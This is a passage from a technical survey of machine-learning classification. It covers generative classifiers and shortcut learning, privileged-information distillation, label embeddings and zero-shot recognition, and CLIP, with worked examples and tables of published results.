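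Clark and Jaini also found a case where trying every word doesn't work. Imagen first makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more networks enlarge it. The enlarging networks were poor classifiers. They rely heavily on the small picture, which already contains nearly everything they need, so changing the word hardly changes their output. The method fails for the opposite reason on a network that copies the word, because that network relies on the word too much.

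The computation has since become faster. *Noise Matters* (2025) trains the noise samples instead of drawing them at random. On ImageNet, the trained noise raised accuracy by 3.19% over averaging five random samples and took about 24% of the time, including training.

A better generator isn't necessarily a better classifier. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on questions about the objects in a picture and their attributes, positions and number. The newest version makes the best pictures of complex scenes, but it averaged 39%, compared with 43% for earlier versions. All three did well on pictures they had generated themselves and worse on pictures from the other versions, with the newest losing the most. Jeong and colleagues recovered much of its loss on real photographs by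 reweighting the noise levels, with weights chosen using 5% of the target data. The adjusted classifier therefore needs a small number of labelled examples and is no longer zero-shot.

### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a shortcut gives the right answer. A model of p(x | w) has to account for the whole input, so training also pushes it to learn the other features. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether this makes a difference on five standard datasets with a known shortcut or change between training and test. In one of them, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair. Very few of the blond people in the training photographs are men, so ordinary classifiers learn to use gender as a clue.

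The researchers trained every model from scratch. The table compares accuracy on ordinary test examples with accuracy on hard ones, which are either the group on which the classifier is least accurate or examples from a new source, such as a hospital not in the training data.

| Collection | Discriminative, ordinary | Discriminative, hard | Generative, ordinary | Generative, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
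| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on the hard examples in all five collections. They also beat three methods designed to counter shortcuts, although on CelebA they beat the best of these by only half a point. But "avoid" in the title is too strong, since all of them still did worse on the hard examples than on the others. On CivilComments, they also lost nearly 11 points of accuracy on ordinary comments.

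The experiment with comments also shows that learning to predict text was not enough and that the label had to be an input. The researchers used one network design and changed only the position of the label. With the label at the end of the comment, the network learned to predict both the text and the label, and it scored 35.4% on the hard comments, no better than training on the label alone (35.7%). With the label at the beginning, the network had to predict the text from the label, and the researchers classified comments by trying each label. The score rose to 61.4%.

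They then measured how strongly each training example changed the network. The effect of examples that fit the shortcut soon faded in the discriminative model, as in gradient starvation, but not in the generative model, because its predictions of a text can always get a little better.

The result depends on how reliable the useful feature is. Li, Kumar and Pathak studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that fits a bell curve to the features of each category. If the features vary independently within a category, the weight on each one is

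weight = (difference between the category averages) / (variance within a category)

Suppose the useful feature averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its weight is 2 / 0.0225, or about 89. A shortcut that is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the category 90% of the time has averages of +0.8 and −0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is only 4.4. If the useful feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, only slightly more than the shortcut's. The simulations showed the same pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples. It did worse than a discriminative classifier on both ordinary and hard examples when the standard deviation was 0.6.

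The same formula explains why a generative classifier would not solve the problem of a category word written into every input. A word that is always right doesn't vary within its category, so its weight would be infinite. Generative classifiers favor the most consistent cue, so, like spectral decoupling, they can't counter a shortcut that is never wrong.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared the two approaches on nine text datasets, using networks of different sizes. Among single-layer networks, the discriminative one was best once it had enough data. Among 12-layer networks, the generative ones were better with few training examples. Their standard generative model needs one pass per candidate label, so it makes most sense for large networks with little labelled data, or when the test data are likely to differ from the training data.

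### Information that only the teacher receives

The second approach avoids trying every word. In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed *learning using privileged information*. Each training example has an input x, a target y and some privileged information z that is unavailable at test time. They compared z to a teacher's explanations. If the task is to tell cats, dogs and horses apart, z could be the name of the breed.

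The claimed benefit is faster learning. In general, the guaranteed limit on a classifier's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving the limit takes four times as many examples. If some rule can separate the training examples without any errors, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and halving it takes only twice as many.

Vapnik and Rauf Izmailov showed in 2015 how privileged information could give the faster rate even when the categories overlap. Their proof is for support vector machines, which maximize the margin between categories. Each training example has a *slack*, which measures how far it falls on the wrong side of its margin. If a teacher reveals every example's slack, the student can allow for the exceptions, and the remaining problem is separable.

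No real teacher knows these values, so the method estimates them from z. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions for the faster rate. The functions that estimate the slack must be simpler than those the student can learn, and the teacher's explanations must themselves allow learning at a rate faster than 1/√n. The proof also covers only a family of methods based on similarity functions called kernels, not deep networks in general.

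In *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) trained image classifiers with descriptions of an object's attributes, boxes drawn around the object, or tags. They found that this extra information can improve accuracy on pictures that come without it. They interpret the information as showing which training pictures are easy and which are hard.

David Lopez-Paz and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2016 with *generalised distillation*. First, a teacher network learns to predict y from x and z together. Then a student network, which sees only x, learns by minimising

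L = (1 − λ) · ℓ(y, student's prediction) + λ · ℓ(s, student's prediction)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher. s is the teacher's list of probabilities. To calculate it, the program divides the teacher's scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function. For the dog in the earlier softmax example, a temperature of 2 softens the probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0.10 for horse to 0.28, 0.52 and 0.20. From these, the student can learn that this dog looks more like a cat than like a horse, which the plain label "dog" doesn't reveal.

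This only works if z is something other than the answer. If z is the category word and y is the category, the teacher can copy the word. Its probabilities are then the correct label, perhaps smoothed a little by the temperature, with no other information about the animal. The student therefore learns what it would have learned from ordinary training with the word as the target. The breed name would be more useful because it adds information about the animal beyond its category.

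### Gains that disappear with more training

Provodin and colleagues repeated several of the original experiments and found other explanations for the gains. In one experiment, each example consisted of 50 random numbers, and its category depended on a weighted sum of the numbers plus some noise. The teacher also received the sum without the noise. With 200 training examples, the student reached 95% accuracy with distillation, compared with 87% with ordinary training. The gap shrank to one point with 1,000 examples and disappeared with 2,000.

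In another experiment, on handwritten digits, the teacher saw the full images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student saw copies reduced to 7 by 7. Distillation seemed to help because Lopez-Paz and colleagues stopped training after 50 rounds. When Provodin and colleagues trained for longer, an ordinary network caught up with the student. The original comparison also didn't count the teacher's 50 rounds of training.

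They also examined a method called TRAM, which trains one network with two outputs, only one of which receives the privileged information. TRAM worked just as well when they replaced that information with zeros, so its advantage in their simulations must have come from the design of the network.

Finally, they tried both methods on four real datasets. One came from an online shop, where the task was to predict purchases and the privileged information was whether the customer had clicked on the product or put it in the cart. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the teacher scored 73.2, the distilled student 62.9 and an ordinary network 63.1. On the other three datasets, too, the teacher did better than an ordinary network and the distilled student did not.

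The gains shrink as data increases because privileged information can help a student reach its best possible predictions sooner, but can't improve those predictions. A student that can't see z can at best average over its possible values, just as a language model without tags has to average over the possible categories of a text. Ordinary training on x and y has the same average as its target. If z is a click that nobody could have predicted from x, the student can't learn to match the advantage the teacher gets from seeing it.

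Provodin and colleagues do not claim that privileged information never helps. They used two-layer networks on the real data, and all four collections were fairly large. Privileged information can be useful when there are extra examples with x and z but no y, because a teacher can label them for the student to learn from. Most of that benefit probably comes from the additional data.

### Prompts as privileged information

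With language models, the privileged information is usually text in the prompt. In *context distillation*, a model answers questions using a long prompt, and the same model, or a smaller one, is then trained to give similar answers without that prompt.

A newer form is *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the answers. At every token, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to them. This gives the student practice in continuing from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get from only imitating the teacher's finished texts.

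*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used the idea to learn from models that hide their reasoning. Such a model might show that it looked up a customer's order, but not why. The researchers recorded a stronger model's successful actions and gave the teacher either the complete actions, only the names of the tools used, or a hint summarising the actions.

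In their main method, the teacher and the student are a single network. It acts as the teacher when the prompt includes the privileged information and as the student when it doesn't, much as label dropout trains one network with and without the word. The training maximises

J = α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student

Each part rewards success at the task and subtracts a penalty for the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The penalty matters because it is hard for the student to learn from a teacher that behaves in ways the student never would. The teacher needs training too, because the models often couldn't use the privileged information at first. Training both together worked better than training the teacher first and the student afterwards.

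The researchers tested the method on trip planning and customer service. The usual procedure is to train a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs and then continue with trial and error. The new method did better, even when the usual procedure had access to the stronger model's hidden reasoning. An on-policy version beat the usual procedure only in some cases. These results are more encouraging than those of Provodin and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks were different. A weak model rarely completes a long task by itself, so without privileged information it has few successes to learn from.

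### Final answers and hints

The kind of privileged information makes a large difference. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) distilled a language model with 8 billion parameters into one with 1.7 billion. The study varied the privileged information in the prompt during training and tested the student without it on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench, a broad test of language models. The first row of the table gives the student's scores before distillation.

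| Privileged information in training | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| (Student before distillation) | 60.4 | 35.4 |
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Step-by-step hints with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Step-by-step hints without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Summary of the hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |

Using final answers as privileged information left the student worse off than using none, and on C-Eval the student did slightly worse than before distillation. Hints that named the steps without carrying them out helped most. Carrying out the steps in the hints removed the benefit, probably because the worked steps lead straight to the answer.

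Yu and colleagues explain this by separating two reasons why a teacher may do better than its student. The teacher may be more capable, or it may have been given more information. The student can learn from the first advantage but can only imitate the effects of the second. A teacher that is given the answer to a mathematics problem can favor the tokens that lead to it without working anything out, just as a network that receives the category word can ignore the measurements. The student can learn more from a hint such as "first find the length of the third side", because a small model can learn to recognise from a question which step comes first and then use that step on other questions. It usually can't go straight from the question to the answer.

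Imitating a teacher that has access to the answer can also make a student overconfident. Suppose that, given the student's input, the answer to a question is A with a probability of 60% and B with a probability of 40%, while the teacher always gives 99% to the right one. On-policy distillation often minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which strongly penalises the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. The student then does best by giving A a probability of 71%, or 80% if the teacher gives the right answer 99.9%, even though it has learned nothing more about the question.

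This may partly explain what happened when Yu and colleagues gave hints only to the teacher in plain on-policy distillation. The student improved a little faster at first, but later its scores fell and its outputs became much less varied. Giving the hints to both models avoided the mismatch, but the student still gained less than it did from distillation without hints.

Their own method, which produced the scores in the table, tries to tell the two kinds of advantage apart at every token. It gives the hint to both models and measures

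A = |log p_teacher(token | hint) − log p_student(token | hint)|

Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 with the hint, and the student gives it 0.2 without the hint. If the student's probability rises to 0.85 when it also gets the hint, A is only 0.06, and most of the gap was due to missing information. If it rises only to 0.3, A is 1.1, and the teacher can evidently use the hint in a way the student can't. The method makes the student imitate the teacher fully when A is large and only lightly when it is small. When the student is more confident than the teacher, or neither is confident, the method mildly guides the student toward the predictions it makes when given the hint.

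The benefit of hints may therefore depend on this method. The row without privileged information is also a weak baseline, because the method needs such information to work as intended. Plain on-policy distillation without hints scored 65.2 on C-Eval and 40.9 on LiveBench. Compared with those scores, the best hints add about 6 and 9 points, rather than 8 and 10.

Final answers did help when Yu and colleagues distilled models that answer questions about pictures. A student whose training included the answers scored 64.6 and 63.2 on two tests, compared with 63.2 and 60.0 without privileged information. Training with boxes around the relevant objects, labelled with the objects' names, raised the scores further, to 67.4 and 67.2.

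## Label embeddings and zero-shot classification

Label dropout, trying every word and distillation all deal with networks that take the category word as an input. A network that matches inputs to words avoids the problem of a missing word at test, because its encoder, the part that turns the input into a vector, never receives the word. The system uses words only afterwards, when it compares that vector with the vectors of the candidate words. The encoder therefore processes an unlabelled input at test the same way it processed every input in training.

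### Categories as vectors

An ordinary classifier has a separate list of weights for each category. Pappas and Henderson (2018), in *GILE*, point out that this is why it can't answer with a new one: training never adjusted any weights for that category. With label embeddings, all the categories share the table of weights M in the matching score, which is shorter to write with x for the encoder's vector and w for the word's:

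s(x, w) = xᵀMw

A new category needs only a new w, so the system can answer with one that had no labelled examples.

Suppose each word vector has two entries, one for "horse-shaped" and one for "striped". Horse is (1, 0), tiger is (0, 1) and zebra is (1, 1). Training included horses, tigers and some other animals, but no zebras. Given a picture of a zebra, the network computes Mᵀx = (0.9, 0.8), which means the animal looks horse-shaped and striped. The cosine of the angle between this output and each word vector is 0.75 for horse, 0.66 for tiger and 1.00 for zebra, so the answer is zebra.

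The cosine divides the score by the lengths of the two vectors, which matters because zebra has a longer vector than horse. For an ordinary horse with an output of (0.9, 0.1), the undivided scores are 0.9 for horse and 1.0 for zebra, which gives the wrong answer. The cosines are 0.99 for horse and 0.78 for zebra, so horse correctly scores higher. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015) found in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* that giving all word vectors the same length raised accuracy on unseen animals from 44.9% to 48.5%.

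Unlike an image generator used as a classifier, the encoder has to run only once per picture, however many candidates there are.

### Training the shared weights

Many of these systems train on a ranking loss, which penalizes every wrong word v whose score comes too close to that of the right word w:

L = Σ_v max(0, margin − s(x, w) + s(x, v))

In the earlier example of matching, a dog scored 0.81 for dog, 0.73 for cat and 0.59 for horse. With a margin of 0.1, cat is too close by 0.02 and horse is far enough away, so the loss is 0.02. Xian and colleagues show that several well-known methods differ mainly in how they combine these penalties. One adds the penalties for all the wrong words, another counts only the largest penalty, and a third gives the most weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

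Cross-entropy works too. *Discriminative Learning of Latent Features for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2018) applies it to the scores of all the training categories, as in an ordinary classifier.

Regression is simpler but tends to do worse. It minimises the squared distance between Mᵀx and the right word vector, but doesn't penalise the output for being closer to a wrong one. Akata and colleagues compared the three methods on the same unseen animals and got 44.5% accuracy with regression, 47.9% with a loss that counts only the highest-scoring wrong class and 48.5% with a ranking loss.

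### Attributes that never vary

Each step of training on a ranking loss changes M in proportion to x(w − v)ᵀ, where w is the vector for the right word and v is the vector for a wrong one. M therefore changes only in directions where the training categories differ. If every training animal lives on land, the "lives on land" position is zero in every difference, and the weights for it keep their starting values, so the system cannot detect that an unseen dolphin lives in water. Regression also fails, because it learns to output "lives on land" for everything, including the dolphin.

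The zebra example would fail too if the network had trained only on horses and tigers. Every difference would be (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so a network whose weights start at zero would always produce an output of the form (a, −a). The score for zebra would be a − a = 0, and either horse or tiger would score higher. Including lions, which are neither horse-shaped nor striped, adds the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network can learn the two attributes separately.

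Attributes that vary together cause a milder version of this. If all the striped animals in the training pictures stand in tall grass, the network may learn to detect grass instead of stripes. Such correlations are common. Akata and colleagues compressed 85 attributes of animals into 25 numbers, and accuracy fell only from 48.5% to about 45%.

Training can't teach a model to distinguish two categories that have the same description. With only these two attributes, horse and donkey are both (1, 0), so they get the same score for every picture. The designer has to add an attribute that separates them, such as long ears.

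### From pixel codes to attributes

In 2008 Hugo Larochelle, Dumitru Erhan and Yoshua Bengio studied the problem under the name "zero-data learning". They used a picture of each character, 7 by 5 pixels, as its label vector, and their system could recognise digits that had been absent from training. Akata and colleagues note that this method is hard to extend to categories in general. A category such as "fruit" can't be drawn in 35 pixels the way a digit can.

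A year later, *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, used descriptions instead. In their example, five yes-or-no questions ask whether an animal is furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, eats meat and moves slowly, so a dog's description is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The system first predicts the answers from the input, then looks up the category with the closest description. Their definition requires every category to have a unique description, which excludes the case of the horse and the donkey.

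They also proved a guarantee for classifiers of this kind, similar to that of an error-correcting code. If every other category differs from the right one in at least five attributes, the system can get any two attributes wrong and its prediction will still be closest to the right description. In the two-attribute example, a zebra differs from a horse only in its stripes, so getting that one attribute wrong is enough to make the system mistake a zebra for a horse.

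For p yes-or-no attributes, of which the system can get τ wrong, the guaranteed probability of a correct answer is

(1 − δ)^p · B · (1 − γ)

The first factor is the chance that training makes all p attribute classifiers accurate enough. B is the chance that they make no more than τ mistakes on a given input, and 1 − γ is the chance that the closest description is then the right one. With d measurements per input, the number of training examples needed is at least

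(p/τ) · [4 log(2/δ) + 8(d + 1) log(13p/τ)]

If there are 200 attributes and the system can get 20 of them wrong, each classifier may err 10% of the time. B is then only about 56%, because classifiers that make 20 mistakes on average will often make more. With 500 measurements per input, the formula gives a requirement of roughly 200,000 examples or more. The guarantee shows that widely spaced descriptions help, but its requirements are far too strict to explain results from small experiments, including the one in the same paper.

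In that experiment, researchers tried to work out from a brain scan which word a person was thinking about. Nine people each looked at 60 nouns with small drawings, such as "bear" and "truck", while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers kept 500 of about 20,000 locations in each scan. They trained the system on 58 words, then had it match the scans for the other two to the right words, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The system was right 80.9% of the time when the word vectors came from people's answers to 218 questions, such as "Can you hold it?", and 69.7% of the time when the vectors recorded how often each noun occurred near 5,000 common words.

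In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used attributes to classify photographs. They collected over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animals and described each kind by 85 attributes, using an existing table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. In the standard test, a system trains on 40 kinds and then classifies pictures of the other ten.

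Their method trains a separate classifier for each attribute and multiplies the probabilities. If the numbers in the zebra's output of (0.9, 0.8) are probabilities, horse gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, tiger gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and zebra gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying treats the attributes as independent, which they usually aren't. Lampert reported 40.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

Akata and colleagues first published their alternative in 2013. They dropped the separate attribute classifiers and trained M directly to rank the right animal first. They also compared several kinds of label vector on the animals and on 200 bird species, 50 of which they kept out of training.

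| Method and label vector | 10 unseen animals | 50 unseen birds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attribute classifiers, yes-or-no attributes | 41.0% | 12.3% |
| Ranking, yes-or-no attributes | 44.6% | 22.3% |
| Ranking, graded attributes | 48.5% | 26.9% |
| Ranking, position in a hierarchy of concepts | 40.4% | 18.5% |
| Ranking, word vector learned from Wikipedia | 32.5% | 16.8% |

Ranking helped even with the same yes-or-no attributes, and graded attributes helped further because they also record how typical a feature is. On the birds, the ranking method was worse than the separate classifiers at predicting the attributes but more than twice as good at naming the species, which was the only task its training rewarded.

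These advantages depend on a shortage of examples. When Akata and colleagues trained on labelled pictures of all 50 animals, one-hot codes scored 52.3% and attributes 52.5%, and even random label vectors did well. On the birds, one-hot codes scored 26.6% and attributes 21.6%.

### Word vectors for thousands of categories

People have to supply attributes, and judging 85 attributes for each of 20,000 categories would take 1.7 million judgments. Word vectors are less accurate in the table above, but a program can learn them from ordinary text. Frome, Corrado and colleagues used such vectors in *DeViSE* (2013) to attempt zero-shot classification on a much larger scale.

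They trained word vectors on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia and, separately, an image network on the thousand categories of ImageNet. They then replaced the image network's output layer with a table of weights, M, which they trained with a ranking loss to match pictures to the vectors of their labels. Finally, they adjusted the rest of the image network. Training M with regression instead of the ranking loss gave about half the accuracy.

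The system should recognise an oceanic whitetip shark without having seen one, because word vectors learned from text place its name near the names of sharks in the training pictures. On the thousand training categories, a version with longer word vectors was right 54.9% of the time, close to the 55.6% of an ordinary classifier. On 1,589 new categories closely related to them, its first answer was right 6.0% of the time, and the right answer was among its first 20 for 36.4% of pictures. With all 20,841 new categories as candidates, the first answer was right 0.8% of the time. Both first-answer scores on new categories are roughly a hundred times chance or more, but they are too low for labelling pictures in practice.

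### Matching texts to topics

The same approach works for texts. Pappas and Henderson trained networks to assign subject headings to biomedical articles, using 6.7 million articles from 2004 or earlier for training and 4.9 million later ones for testing. Each of the about 26,000 headings had a description, 35 words long on average, and its label vector was the average of the description's word vectors.

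They argued that xᵀMw is too simple because it can capture only linear relationships between texts and labels. Their system passes the text's vector and the label's vector through separate nonlinear layers, multiplies the results position by position, and takes a weighted sum. They train it with cross-entropy to decide separately whether each label fits. None of the weights belong to a particular label, so the system can score new labels.

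The table gives average precision, which is high when the right headings come near the top of the ranking.

| Output layer | Headings seen in training | Unseen headings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, separate weights for each heading | 42.4 | Not possible |
| xᵀMw | 41.9 | 10.6 |
| Nonlinear matching | 44.4 | 13.0 |

All three networks process the articles in the same way, so the differences in their results come from the output layer. The nonlinear version was slightly better than the ordinary classifier even on headings seen in training, which earlier matching systems had not managed. On unseen headings, its top-ranked heading was still wrong for 92% of the articles.

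### CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) without a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained two encoders from scratch, one for pictures and one for text, so that each picture's vector would be close to the vector of its own caption.

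Each training step uses a batch of N pictures and their N captions. The program calculates the cosine s_ij between every picture i and every caption j, which gives an N-by-N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss for the pictures is

L_pictures = −(1/N) Σ_i log[exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)]

This is ordinary cross-entropy, with the captions in the batch as the categories. The program also computes a cross-entropy loss for each caption, with the pictures in the batch as the categories, and averages the two losses.

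The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in the cosine affect the probabilities. Suppose a picture of a horse has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.20 with the caption of a tiger and 0.05 with that of a car. With τ = 1, the right caption gets a probability of 37%. With τ = 0.07, CLIP's initial value, it gets 79%. The network adjusts τ during training.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each picture was compared with its own caption and 32,767 others. Telling a horse from a car takes little detail, but a batch of that size probably contains several horses, and to tell them apart the encoders have to use whatever else the captions mention. The loss counts every other picture's caption as wrong, even when it fits just as well.

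"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" describes an initial attempt to train a network to write a picture's caption. That network learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing word prediction with matching pictures to captions made learning another four times faster. Many different captions can fit one picture, and matching doesn't require the network to predict the exact wording.

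To classify a picture, someone writes a short text for each category, such as "an image of a zebra". The text encoder turns each text into a vector t_w, which *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) calls a class prototype. If v is the picture's vector and all vectors have a length of 1, the probability of each word is

p(w | x) = exp(v·t_w/τ) / Σ_u exp(v·t_u/τ)

This has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, except that the weights for each category come from the text encoder instead of from labelled pictures. Adding a category therefore requires one more line of text.

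CLIP reached about 76% accuracy on ImageNet, matching ResNet-50, a standard image network. It did so without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures used to train ResNet-50. An earlier system that learned from web text had reached 11.5% in 2017. By 2025 the strongest encoders of this type, such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, reached about 85%.

The standard text encoder is small and reads at most 77 tokens, so it may misunderstand a complicated description. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a system, trained on industrial-scale data, that replaces it with a language model of about a billion parameters. However, *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that a larger text encoder is not always better.

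Zero-shot classification may not require captions. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) starts from an ordinary classifier, which has a list of weights for each category. It treats those weights as a summary of what the category looks like and trains a small network to align them with text vectors. The classifier can then accept names that were not on its original list.

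### When old and new categories compete

Most of the scores above come from the easier kind of zero-shot test, in which only new categories are possible answers. Classifiers do much worse in generalized zero-shot tests, where the training categories are also possible answers, because they favor those categories. Frome and colleagues measured this effect by testing the same system with and without the thousand training categories among the possible answers.

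| New categories | First answer right, new names only | First answer right, old names allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,589, closely related to the old ones | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| 7,860, including more distant ones | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 20,841, all available | 0.8% | 0.3% |

In the first row, adding the old names made the candidate list less than two thirds longer but reduced accuracy by a factor of more than seven. The right answer still ranked among the first 20 candidates for 22.7% of the pictures, compared with 36.4% without the old names.

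The experiment with brain scans had the same problem. When the system had to choose among the held-out word and the 59 training words, it picked the right one in 12 of 540 attempts, barely more than the nine expected by chance. It did better with a list of 941 nouns, picking the right word 26 times. Palatucci and colleagues say the system was "undoubtedly biased" towards its training words, which were the only possible wrong answers on the short list.

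The bias comes from training, which raises the scores of old words for pictures that resemble their examples and never does so for new words. Suppose a picture of a zebra in poor light produces an output of (0.9, 0.3). The cosines are 0.95 for horse and 0.89 for zebra, so the answer is horse. If horse weren't a candidate, zebra would have the highest score by a wide margin.

The usual remedy, calibration, subtracts a constant from the scores of all the old categories. Here any constant above 0.054 corrects the answer. But a picture of a horse behind a fence might produce (0.9, 0.35), with cosines of 0.93 for horse and 0.92 for zebra, and any constant above 0.017 makes the system label it a zebra. Calibration can remove a general preference for old categories, but it can't separate pictures whose outputs overlap. For those, the constant only affects which kind of mistake is more common. The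 designer has to choose it without any examples of the new categories, usually by setting aside some of the old ones and treating them as new.

Another approach first decides whether a picture shows an object from a new category. Richard Socher and colleagues built a system that did this with eight old categories and two new ones. If the picture looked familiar, an ordinary classifier named it. Otherwise, the system chose the new category whose word was closest. Frome and colleagues point out that this has the same trade-off, since a stricter test for familiarity sends more objects from old categories to the wrong classifier.

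The size of the bias depends on the method. In a test with 200 new categories, an older system using a hand-built hierarchy of concepts had the right answer among its top five answers for 35.7% of pictures, compared with 31.8% for DeViSE. When the 800 old categories were also allowed as answers, the older system fell to 1.9% and DeViSE to 9.0%.

### Whether the categories are really new

With CLIP, it is harder to say which categories are new. Radford and colleagues gathered its training data by searching for pictures whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 terms, and they kept up to 20,000 pictures for each term. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, so the search included the name of every ImageNet category. CLIP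 was not trained on ImageNet's labels, but its training data very probably included many pictures of zebras with the word "zebra" in the caption.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) examined how much this matters by counting how often concepts occur in the training data of such systems and comparing the counts with accuracy. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so if going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds ten percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another ten. The researchers left concepts that never occurred out of their main analysis. When they included these concepts, average accuracy on them was significantly lower than on the others, especially the very common ones.

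Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" for transfer to a new collection of pictures without training on any of its examples. CLIP does that whether or not its training data included zebras, so its defenders can reply that it was never meant to pass the older test. This is a fair defense of CLIP's usefulness, and few users will mind that it has seen zebras before. But it doesn't show that CLIP can abstract, because a system that has seen thousands of captioned zebras doesn't need to combine "horse-shaped" with "striped" to recognise another one.

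A second reply is that the counts show only a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. Many are species or aircraft models that differ only in small details, which would also be hard for an ordinary classifier. Low accuracy on concepts that never occurred also doesn't prove that nothing transfers to them, because the relevant comparison is with chance, not with common concepts. DeViSE was right only 6.0% of the time on closely related new categories, but that was nearly a hundred times better than guessing.

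To separate these explanations, researchers could train one system on a full collection and another on the same collection with all pictures and mentions of zebras removed, then test both on zebras. The older experiments came closer to this design because the researchers knew exactly which categories had labelled pictures in training. Their scores, which are far lower than CLIP's, are therefore better evidence of what a label vector alone can contribute.

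## How much the meaning of the words contributes

A category word groups a network's training examples, because everything called "dog" belongs together. It can also relate categories to one another, for instance by placing dogs nearer to cats than to cars, and bring in knowledge from text, such as that zebras have stripes. Only the relations and the knowledge depend on what the word means. If an experimenter replaced "cat", "dog" and "horse" with three nonsense words throughout the training data, the grouping would stay the same.

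The three usually arrive together, so researchers separate them by taking some away.

| Training signal | Groups examples | Relates categories | Adds knowledge from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures alone | No | No | No |
| One-hot codes or random labels | Yes | No | No |
| Positions in a hierarchy of concepts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Captions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Experiments by Akata and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a label matters when its category has no labelled examples. When every animal had labelled pictures, one-hot codes did as well as attributes, so grouping the pictures was enough. For unseen animals, the system had no groups of examples to learn from, and attributes did better than positions in a hierarchy.

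### Labels that mean nothing

*Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether spoken names, like those children hear, make better labels than the codes networks usually get. A speech program pronounced each category's name, and the researchers turned the recording into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that gives the strength of each pitch at each moment. They trained image networks to produce the right spectrogram for each picture, and took the category whose spectrogram was nearest to the network's output as its answer.

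They also tried meaningless labels of the same size. One was the spectrogram cut into 64 slices and rearranged so that it no longer sounds like a word. Another was a picture of ten randomly placed blobs, and a third was a grid filled with a single number. The table gives the accuracy of the deepest of their three network designs on two collections of small photographs.

| Label | 10 categories | 100 categories |
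|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 93.2% | 70.0% |
| Spoken name | 92.7% | 69.5% |
| Spoken name, cut up and reordered | 92.9% | 69.4% |
| Random blobs | 93.1% | 70.6% |
| One repeated number | 89.4% | 24.5% |

The repeated number probably did badly because it puts the categories on a single line. Suppose the label for cat is −80, dog is −40 and horse is 0, and a blurred picture is 40% likely to be a cat, 20% a dog and 40% a horse. An output of −40 has the smallest expected error, so the network predicts "dog", the least likely of the three. With 100 categories spread over the same range, neighboring labels are only 0.8 apart. One-hot codes and random blobs don't have this problem, because the average of two labels is not close to a third.

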